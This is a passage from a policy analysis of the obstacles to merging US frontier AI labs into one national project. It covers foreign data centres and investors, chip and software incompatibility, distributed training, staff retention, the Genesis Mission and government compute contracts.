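The host country controls the land, the power supply and access to the building. At full capacity, the Abu Dhabi campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The government can shut the campus down by cutting the power, without seizing any chips. It could also use its own laws to requisition the computers or stop data from leaving the country. Richardson and colleagues warn that a legal claim based on a company's nationality isn't enough for control, which also depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments.

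An American company's foreign subsidiary can receive conflicting orders from the US government and its host government, as happened in 1982. The Reagan administration forbade American companies' foreign subsidiaries to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Europe. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, a Texas company, to deliver its compressors, and the subsidiary complied. The administration cut the subsidiary off from American exports but lifted the pipeline controls within months.

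The UAE would have to weigh a similar refusal against its need for American chips and military protection. But it also expects to use Stargate UAE for its own purposes. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. If an American project took most of the capacity, the UAE would lose much of what it had bargained for.

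### What foreign shareholders could claim

Japan's SoftBank held about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025. Reuters' *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* (2026) reported in December that OpenAI was in talks to install about 300 megawatts of its own chips in a data centre leased from SB Energy, which SoftBank also backs. Abu Dhabi's technology fund, MGX, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Singapore's state fund GIC and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund have bought shares in Anthropic.

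The Fifth Amendment protects these investors too. During the First World War, the US government requisitioned a Russian company's contracts for two ships under construction. In *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court held that the company, as a friendly foreign owner, was entitled to just compensation, even though the United States did not recognize the Soviet government.

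Treaties would add only limited protection for foreign investors. The United States has no investment treaty with the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Qatar that lets their funds sue it before an international tribunal. A 1953 treaty with Japan requires prompt payment for property that either country takes, but SoftBank could not enforce it alone. Japan would have to take up the claim, if necessary at the International Court of Justice.

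GIC is better placed because the 2003 US-Singapore trade agreement lets investors bring their own arbitration claims. That could help a shareholder avoid the problem in the AIG case, where the American courts held that the claim belonged to the company. Many tribunals have let shareholders claim for a fall in the value of their shares, although the US government argues that they should not. The government would also rely on a clause allowing each country to take whatever measures it considers necessary for its essential security. A national AI project would be an obvious case for that clause, so GIC might do no better at arbitration than in an American court.

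A foreign investor's most effective response might be to stop investing. Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). At Epoch AI's estimated cost for Stargate UAE, $37.9 billion for one gigawatt, the round would pay for between half and four-fifths of a gigawatt. That amount is about 4% of what the five big cloud companies were spending each year, so losing it would hurt OpenAI much more than it would hurt a national project with federal money.

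The terms of a takeover would affect how much foreign investment and computing power the United States lost. Foreign investors who were paid the market price might reinvest elsewhere in the American AI industry. If they were paid only a token amount, as in *AI 2027*, the UAE could reasonably argue that the US government had broken the bargain behind Stargate UAE, and keep the Abu Dhabi computers for itself.

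### Whether the computers at home are enough

A supporter of consolidation could reply that the project doesn't need foreign sites. In *AI 2027*, American companies have 70% of the world's AI compute and the merged project ends up with 50%. The table shows how much of the remaining American compute the project would need if it couldn't use any compute located abroad.

| American compute abroad | Left at home, as a share of the world total | Part the project would need |
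|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 71% |
| 7% | 65% | 77% |
| 12% | 62% | 81% |
| 29% | 50% | All of it |

The reply is strong if either of the two lower estimates of the foreign share is right. Many foreign chips would probably be among the fifth of the world's compute that the scenario already leaves out. Even if all of them were in large clusters that the project had counted on, it would still have about 45% of the world total without them, four and a half times as much as its Chinese rival.

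The project would depend much more on foreign countries for new chips. If world compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, about 70% of the world's compute a year after the merger will come from chips made after it. The president can order Nvidia to deliver its chips to the project first, but most of them are made in Taiwan, and the Defense Production Act does not bind factories there.

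## Google's merger of Brain and DeepMind and the work of combining labs

A national project can benefit from the chips it gets only if its software runs on them and its researchers can work together. The best evidence on how long this takes comes from Google, which had two leading AI labs until April 2023. Google Brain, based mainly in California, had helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, was known for AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. The labs had the same owner and used the same chips, and their leaders agreed to the merger, so combining them should have been much easier than combining OpenAI and Anthropic.

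### How long Google's merger took

Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told the podcast Latent Space in February 2026 that he had written a one-page memo calling it stupid to fragment the company's resources. Brain and DeepMind were each building large models, which divided Google's chips and its best people. *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis as saying that even Google didn't have enough compute for two frontier projects.

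Google announced the merger on April 20, 2023, with Hassabis in charge. It released the first joint flagship model, Gemini, seven and a half months later, on December 6, but the largest version didn't reach the public until February 2024. The work had started before the announcement. Hassabis wrote in a note to staff, published by Google DeepMind (2023), that the leaders had been coordinating their efforts "over recent months".

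The labs had become internal rivals, according to The Next Web, and many people expected the merger to fail. Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, credits the merger's success to a method DeepMind had used for AlphaGo and AlphaFold. At a chosen moment, managers stopped open-ended research and moved everyone onto one shared codebase with a defined goal, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with him. Even so, Google did not have a model clearly ahead of its rivals until Gemini 3 in November 2025, 31 months after the merger.

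The lead didn't last. Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines by August 2026. In a Reuters report carried in Calcalist's *Sergey Brin is pushing Google to go all in on Gemini*, two people familiar with the work said that coding had received too few resources because computing capacity was short and Gemini's many project leaders disagreed. Four people blamed bureaucracy for slow releases. DeepMind and Google's cloud business also clashed over who got the company's chips. In August, Hassabis gave up day-to-day control to his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports directly to Google's chief executive.

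The merger may not have caused these problems, and Google might have done worse with two labs. But more than three years after the merger, managers were still arguing over chips and priorities. *AI 2027* allows about a month for the leaders of several rival companies to join one project.

### What rival labs would have to make compatible

Brain and DeepMind both trained their models on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, with largely the same software. Most other labs began with Nvidia's graphics chips (GPUs), and Anthropic also relies heavily on Amazon's Trainium. Engineers write most AI programs in frameworks that can run on several kinds of chip, but the heaviest calculations depend on kernels, small programs that engineers tune to one kind of chip and have to rewrite for another.

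The chips also come in groups of different sizes. Nvidia's recent racks join 72 chips with very fast links, Amazon joins 64 Trainium2 chips, and Google can join 9,216 of its newest TPUs. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers divide it among many, and a division that works well on TPUs may be slow on Nvidia's racks.

Mistakes in this work can be hard to notice. In August and September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse, and Anthropic took weeks to find and fix them all. One came from a fault in the compiler for TPUs, which sometimes made Claude skip the most probable next word. Anthropic already had years of experience with several kinds of chip, much more than a newly merged lab would have.

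Engineers can move a trained model to another kind of chip by copying its weights, once they have the software to run it there. But they can't combine Claude and GPT by averaging their weights, because the two models have different designs and their weights don't correspond. The project would have to choose one model or train a new one, perhaps using an existing model's answers as training data.

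The gains from different research methods don't simply add up either. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Noam Shazeer, then one of Gemini's leaders, estimated offhand that improvements that work separately fail to work well together about half the time. His estimate came from inside a single lab, where researchers share a codebase. OpenAI and Anthropic developed their methods on different models, so those methods may conflict more often.

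Security clearances would divide the staff. The Pentagon took 18 months to clear Anthropic for top-secret work. Much of DeepMind's leadership is in London, and many researchers at American labs are foreign citizens, who can't ordinarily get an American clearance. If the project admitted only cleared staff to its main work, it would exclude some of the people the merger was meant to bring in.

| What a lab brings | What the project could use at once | What it would have to build or settle |
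|---|---|---|
| Chips | Programs that already run on them | Versions of the project's own software |
| Trained models | Their answers, including code and training data | A new joint model |
| Training data | Text and code the lab has already cleaned | A common format, and permission to share customers' data |
| Research methods | Ideas that researchers can explain | Tests of which methods work together |
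| Staff | Work on systems they already know | Clearances and one set of priorities |

### Why distant clusters do not make one large computer

In each step of training a large model, groups of chips work through different parts of the data and calculate how every parameter should change. They normally have to combine their results before the next step can begin, so a slow connection between two groups delays both.

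Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each correction takes two bytes. Two data centres training it together would have to send each other two terabytes at every step. If the calculation for each step takes five seconds and the link carries 100 gigabits per second, the transfer takes 160 seconds, and the chips are idle 97% of the time. To finish the transfer in five seconds, the link would have to carry 3.2 terabits per second, 32 times as much.

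Distance is a smaller problem. Dean said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a delay of 50 milliseconds hardly matters when each training step takes several seconds. Google already runs its largest training jobs across several metropolitan areas over very fast links. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a similar connection between new data centres in Wisconsin and Georgia, about 700 miles apart.

But Google and Microsoft planned these networks for their own sites. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, billions of dollars' worth of fibre cable links OpenBrain's campuses, so they work almost as if they were next door to each other. The rivals' campuses would need equally fast links to OpenBrain's. The government might find spare cable on some routes, but it couldn't lay new cable across the country in a month.

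Researchers have also found ways for groups of chips to communicate less often during training. In DiLoCo, a method that DeepMind published in 2023, each group trains on its own for about 500 steps before sharing its changes. In the example above, the chips would work for 2,500 seconds between transfers and be idle only 6% of the time. DiLoCo matched ordinary training in tests with eight groups of chips, but the largest model had only 400 million parameters. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train a model with 10 billion parameters across three continents, and kept the chips busy 83% of the time. These results are promising, but they don't establish that a national project could depend on the method, because frontier models are far larger.

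#### Work that spreads easily

Much of a lab's work doesn't need fast links between data centres. When millions of people use a model, each request can go to a different data centre. Researchers also run many small experiments that don't depend on one another.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, falls in between. Most of the computing often goes into the practice attempts, which can run almost anywhere. A central site collects the results, updates the model and sends out the new version. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would take 80 seconds to send over the same 100-gigabit link, and the other sites could keep practising with the old version until the new one arrived. Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model in roughly this way in 2025, using computers around the world.

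This helps the case for pooling in *AI 2027*, because OpenBrain's biggest shortage in September 2027 is compute for experiments. Its Chinese competitors divide their work similarly. One campus might train a new model while another produces training data and a third runs experiments.

### Three clusters with different chips

Suppose a national project takes over three sets of chips. Epoch AI puts Amazon's Indiana campus, which uses only Trainium2 chips, at about 500,000 H100-equivalents, and Colossus 1, which uses Nvidia chips, at about 300,000. The third set is a tenth of Google's fleet, or about 500,000 H100-equivalents of TPUs. Their nominal total is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents.

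On the first day, the project can use 38% of the total if its software runs only on TPUs, or 23% if it runs only on Nvidia chips. If it starts with TPUs and its engineers later get the software running on the other two clusters at 70% of full speed, those clusters would add the equivalent of 560,000, bringing the useful total to 1.06 million, or 82%. But the largest single training run would still have only 500,000, unless the project also had fast links between the clusters or a method like DiLoCo that worked at that scale.

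Anthropic would start with a large advantage because it already uses all three kinds of chip. A merger built around its software would avoid much of this work. If the government instead chose the lab with the best model, it might pick a different lab and have to wait for engineers to do the work.

### Whether half the world's compute is easy to integrate

*AI 2027* treats 70% of the world's compute as American-owned and 50% as easy to integrate. OpenBrain already has 20%, so the merger has to add another 30%. The scenario's compute forecast expects a world total of 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027, so the merger would have to add about 30 million, six times all the compute Google owned at the end of 2025.

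Many of those chips would probably be different from OpenBrain's. If Google still owns a quarter of the world's AI compute, mostly in TPUs, and the president takes three-fifths of every rival's compute, Google will supply 15 of the 30 percentage points that OpenBrain gains. If OpenBrain had trained only on Nvidia chips, it would have to adapt its software before it could use half of the new compute. It would have less software to adapt if it already rented TPUs.

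jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier lab, thinks a government could reassign an existing data centre within weeks, provided the receiving lab could run it. If so, the scenario's estimate is plausible for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving users, though with so many chips of different kinds the work would probably take several months. It is much less plausible for one training run that uses all 50 points. The footnote also leaves out chips that would be too hard to secure, and if existing data centres are as exposed to Chinese spying as Harris and Harris fear, that group could be much larger than 20 points.

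### Staff who can leave

Unlike chips, researchers can resign. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By November 20, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. OpenAI announced Altman's return the next day. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but the company would have had almost no staff if the signatories had left. Loyalty was probably not their only motive, since the dismissal also endangered a planned sale of employees' shares.

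Google's recent departures show how quickly senior people can leave even without a revolt. In one week in June 2026, Shazeer went to OpenAI and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Dean and Oriol Vinyals, Gemini's original technical leaders, left in August to found a startup. Employees told Nolan that people were leaving for more money at rivals, out of frustration at falling behind, and in the hope of getting rich from shares in labs that had not yet gone public. A national project could match the salaries but probably couldn't offer shares with the same potential.

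Military work would drive some people away. After Google agreed in April to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, more than 580 employees signed a letter asking the company to reconsider. Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, resigned over the deal, and some London staff began trying to unionize. Google kept the contract, so protest alone doesn't always work. OpenAI's employees had more power because nearly all of them threatened to leave at once and Microsoft was ready to hire them.

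Closing the rival labs would take away that kind of offer, and a startup without chips can't train a frontier model. Researchers could still retire, move abroad or do less. In jhallard's imagined government takeover, they work fewer late nights and communicate more slowly and formally before anyone important resigns. Officials would find this hard to detect and almost impossible to punish. A severe crisis might instead make researchers work harder, if they believed the project was the country's best chance of avoiding disaster.

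### Whether AI agents could shorten the work

AI agents now write most of the code at the leading labs, so any estimate based on Google's experience in 2023 is less reliable. Much of the work of a merger is programming, and agents are well suited to moving software to a new chip because they can check whether the new version gives the same results as the old one. *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain a 20-fold speedup by the time of the merger, and at that rate six months of programming would take about nine days.

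Agents might also reduce the number of people who have to coordinate. Dean told Latent Space that five people who each managed 50 agents might communicate much better than five who each managed 50 people. A small group from each lab might then do work that once needed whole departments, and the project could give all of them the best coding model.

Some delays would remain however quickly agents write code. As Shazeer explained, many faults make a model only slightly worse, so engineers may not notice them. Some appear only in large runs, which take time and chips. Agents also can't lay cable or grant clearances. Google fell behind in coding partly because its leaders disagreed about which work should get the chips. Faster programming wouldn't settle such disputes, which would probably be more common in a project led by several former rivals and the president.

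## The Genesis Mission and partial pooling by contract

The US government already pools some AI resources without seizing companies, merging them or taking shares in them. Its broadest programme of this kind is the Genesis Mission, in which the Department of Energy gives scientists access to federal supercomputers, government data and private companies' AI models. Every participating company chose to join. The programme started quickly, but it uses very little compute by a frontier lab's standards, and the labs remain competitors.

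### An order to federal agencies

President Trump created the mission on November 24, 2025, with the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). He compared the effort to the Manhattan Project, but he cited no specific statute and gave officials no new power over companies. Under the order, the energy secretary must build a shared platform from the national laboratories' supercomputers and cloud services, and sign research agreements with outside partners. The secretary had 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem. Everything in the order depends on existing law and the money Congress provides.

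The mission's goal is to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The Department of Energy now calls AI "Super Intelligence", as in its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), but the mission is not an attempt to build superintelligence.

More than 15 agencies had committed over $5 billion to the mission by July 2026, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). That sum also covers research grants, datasets and laboratories, so only part of it pays for computing. The Pentagon expected to contribute more than $200 million in fiscal 2026 and $1.3 billion in 2027, GovCon Wire reported.

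Congress has been less generous. For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office in the Department of Energy and proposed cutting the department's Office of Science by $1.1 billion. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) reports that the House spending bill gave the new office nothing and increased the Office of Science's budget. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that a Senate draft in November limited Genesis work to about $467.8 million.

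Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that a lack of money was limiting it. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), he also disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to it. Anthropic spends $1.2 billion on compute in about 11 days. A national project would need many times that amount, so this dispute is a bad sign for one.

After a year, the mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). It had also brought a new supercomputer, Lux, into use in under a year. Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, reports that Lux entered the November list of the world's fastest supercomputers at number 14 and is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal with the chip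 designer AMD. Most of the research projects are too new to have produced much.

### What the companies share and what they keep

In December 2025, within weeks of the order, 24 organizations signed memorandums of understanding with the Department of Energy. The department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nvidia. Of the owners of the five leading labs, only Meta did not sign.

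The government could sign up so many rivals at once because a memorandum of understanding usually isn't binding. Signing one also didn't protect Anthropic, because about two months later Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products.

By July, partners had promised more than $800 million in support, including cloud credits, access to models, expert help and some cash, according to the Department of Energy (2026). By November the total had reached $2.5 billion, and the consortium had about 70 outside members. Companies normally value credits at their own prices, so these contributions probably cost them less than the stated totals. Scientists who get used to a company's model may also become paying customers.

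| Resource | What participants share | What the owner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Time on federal supercomputers and credits for companies' clouds | The hardware, and control over who else uses it |
| Data | Federal records, such as veterans' health and genetic data and 150 petabytes from NASA | Control over access |
| Models | Permission to use companies' models, and scientific models built by the laboratories | The companies' training methods and their rights in the weights |

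The American Science Cloud distributes scientific models and data to laboratories, companies and other researchers, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*. The executive order requires the energy secretary to write rules on who owns inventions made under the mission and how to protect trade secrets. The order does not require OpenAI to show Anthropic how it trains its models, or either company to train a model for the government. Each company can contribute to the same research project without sharing its most valuable knowledge with the others.

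### OpenAI's o3 on the Venado supercomputer

An earlier arrangement at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico shows how far this kind of sharing can go. In January 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that Venado was running OpenAI's o3.

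The government controlled the machine, Venado, which Los Alamos had installed in 2024 and later moved to a classified network. A contractor runs the laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. Researchers at Los Alamos and two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, shared the system. They planned to use it to study how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats, among other national security work.

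Los Alamos did not say who held o3's weights. A classified network is cut off from the public internet, so o3 could hardly have run on Venado without a copy of the weights there. The government probably had physical custody of that copy, while OpenAI kept the right to decide how it could be used.

The arrangement gave the weapons laboratories a very capable model they could use with secret data, and OpenAI kept its full independence. But OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-5, three weeks before Los Alamos's announcement. Venado also has only 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. That is enough to run a frontier model for researchers but far too few to train a new one.

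### The spy agencies' shortage of chips

In May 2026, officials revealed that the intelligence agencies had a similar need on a much larger scale. The White House had approved their secret $9 billion request for chips and data centres to house them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a story from the New York Times. Congress still had to approve the money. Meanwhile, the administration was redirecting $800 million from other uses to get computing capacity sooner.

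The agencies run their classified AI models mainly on Amazon's cloud. They had too few of Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell chips, which kept the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others from using the latest versions of ChatGPT on classified networks. Money could not fix this quickly, because classified data centres are physically separate from commercial ones and have stricter security, and companies can't readily convert one to the other. This is a serious obstacle to starting a secret national project in seized commercial data centres within weeks.

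The shortage also gave Anthropic some bargaining power. Its Mythos model could run on the agencies' older chips, and the White House let the NSA keep using it even though the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk. Officials said they were finalizing a classified contract that would bar the NSA from using the model on Americans' data. The negotiated contract left out the phrase "any lawful use", which the Pentagon had tried and failed to impose through threats in February.

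#### OpenAI's request for "strategic compute"

A few days after the $9 billion request became public, OpenAI asked Congress to treat the shortage as a lasting problem. In a letter to its four party leaders, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, asked for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, power and technical staff for running advanced AI. He wanted it under government control and ready before an emergency. He gave Venado as an example of what was possible and compared the idea to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of oil. He did not name a price or propose taking compute from anyone.

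The comparison with oil is weak in one respect, because chips soon become outdated while oil keeps for decades. Lehane recognized this problem when he asked for compute that was "refreshable", but replacing the chips regularly would cost far more than buying them once.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in the proposal, because a government with more suitable computers could buy more of its models. The company had already asked the White House in 2025 for measures that included a reserve of the raw materials needed for AI systems, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Its finance chief then suggested that the government could guarantee loans for data centres, but withdrew the remark. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to OpenAI that she feared it was preparing the way for such guarantees. Intelligence officials independently described the shortage, but OpenAI's interest is a reason to compare its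 terms with those of other suppliers.

### The contracts and how long they take

The government can choose among several kinds of contract. Under a cooperative research and development agreement, a federal laboratory and a company work together on a project. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but can't pay the company. It can keep some of the resulting data confidential for up to five years. A user agreement gives outsiders time on a laboratory's machine, usually free if they publish their results.

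The Pentagon often prefers an "other transaction" agreement, which is exempt from most of the usual purchasing rules. Under such an agreement, the Pentagon pays a company to develop a prototype and, if the prototype works, can order more without holding a new competition. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, each worth up to $200 million, took this form.

An agency can also reserve cloud capacity, much as a frontier lab does. Some suppliers are preparing for more of this business. In June 2026 Amazon offered the intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits, according to Konkel (2026) in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*. In July CoreWeave agreed with the defense contractor Leidos to run its AI cloud in data centres accredited for secret work, according to Constantin (2026) in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud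 for US spies*.

The times below are rough guides, and security approvals can add months to any of them.

| Contract | What the government gets | Usual time from proposal to use |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative research agreement | A joint project, and rights to use the results | Several months |
| User agreement | Outside researchers working on its machines | Six or seven months for the largest supercomputers |
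| Other transaction agreement | A prototype, and an easy way to buy more | Two to six months to sign, then the time to build it |
| Reserved cloud capacity | Guaranteed chips for a fixed period | Weeks if a contract and suitable chips exist, about two years if not |

*AI 2027* allows one month for its merger. In that time, the government could obtain computing power only by ordering it under an existing cloud contract, and only if the supplier had spare chips or a Defense Production Act order let it put the government ahead of other customers.

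### How DuPont joined the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which people who want a single AI project often cite, had more in common with these contracts than with a merger. The Army set it up in August 1942, tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, and handed its work to the Atomic Energy Commission on January 1, 1947. The project built new laboratories and factories and paid companies and universities to run most of them. For example, Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran uranium plants in Tennessee, and the University of California ran Los Alamos, all without having to merge with a competitor.

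In November 1942 General Leslie Groves, who led the project, asked the chemical company DuPont to build and run the plants that would make plutonium. DuPont was reluctant because it had little experience of nuclear physics and critics had accused it of profiteering from explosives in the First World War. It agreed in December, on terms designed to avoid that accusation. The government would pay all of DuPont's costs plus a fee of one dollar, protect the company against losses and keep the patents. DuPont did not want to stay in the atomic business after the war, and General Electric replaced it in September 1946.

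DuPont began construction at Hanford, Washington, in March 1943 and started the first reactor there in September 1944, almost 22 months after agreeing to the job. A large American data centre takes about that long today.

An AI lab would find DuPont's terms much harder to accept. DuPont made its money from nylon, paint and explosives, so it lost little by giving up the patents from its plutonium work and leaving the field. If OpenAI gave the government its inventions and stopped making AI after the project ended, it would have no business left. A government copying the Manhattan Project might do better to hire cloud companies to build and run new data centres, because they already do this for other customers.

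### The gap in compute

The table compares these arrangements with the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore, was the fastest supercomputer on the list published in November 2025. Solstice, which the Energy Department announced in October 2025, is a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The estimate for partners' support assumes all $2.5 billion pays for one year of chip rentals at $2 an hour per H100-equivalent. The estimate for the $9 billion request uses Stargate UAE's cost per gigawatt, though a classified site would probably cost more.

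| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Compared with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Venado | About 2,600 | 0.15% |
| El Capitan | About 44,000 | 2.5% |
| Genesis partners' support, if all spent on chips | About 143,000 | 8% |
| Solstice, as planned | About 250,000 | 14% |
| The $9 billion request | About 300,000 | 17% |

OpenAI has grown since then, so the government is probably further behind than these percentages suggest. Supercomputers such as El Capitan also do high-precision scientific calculations that the H100-equivalent does not measure, which makes them more useful for physics than the table implies.

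No law prevents the government from renting much more. Renting as much compute as OpenAI was using would cost about $30 billion a year at the same $2 an hour, 25 times what the administration requested for its new AI and quantum office. The main obstacles would be getting Congress to pay and finding chips that other customers had not already reserved.

Some of the aims behind a single national project don't require that much compute. Through contracts, the government can run the best available models on secret data, test them for dangerous abilities, and use them for science or cyber defense. The labs can also stay private while the government helps protect them from spies. In June 2026, Trump directed national security agencies to work more closely with AI companies and to guard frontier models and data centers from foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies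 to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Contracts could also give one lab a larger lead over China, if the government rented enough compute for that lab. But they could not combine rival labs' research, put the most powerful models under one chain of command or stop the labs from racing each other. A lab that disliked the government's terms could keep training its own models and sell them to other customers.

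Supporters of centralization might still regard contracts as a first step. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a US-led partnership between companies and allied governments to train frontier models. It would begin with a pilot project, expand gradually if that went well, and only later absorb the remaining private projects. Belfield expects that building such institutions could take years or decades. The Genesis Mission could become a pilot of this kind, but it might also make absorbing the private projects harder, because a lab that already has the government as a customer and still owns its models has less reason to give up its independence.
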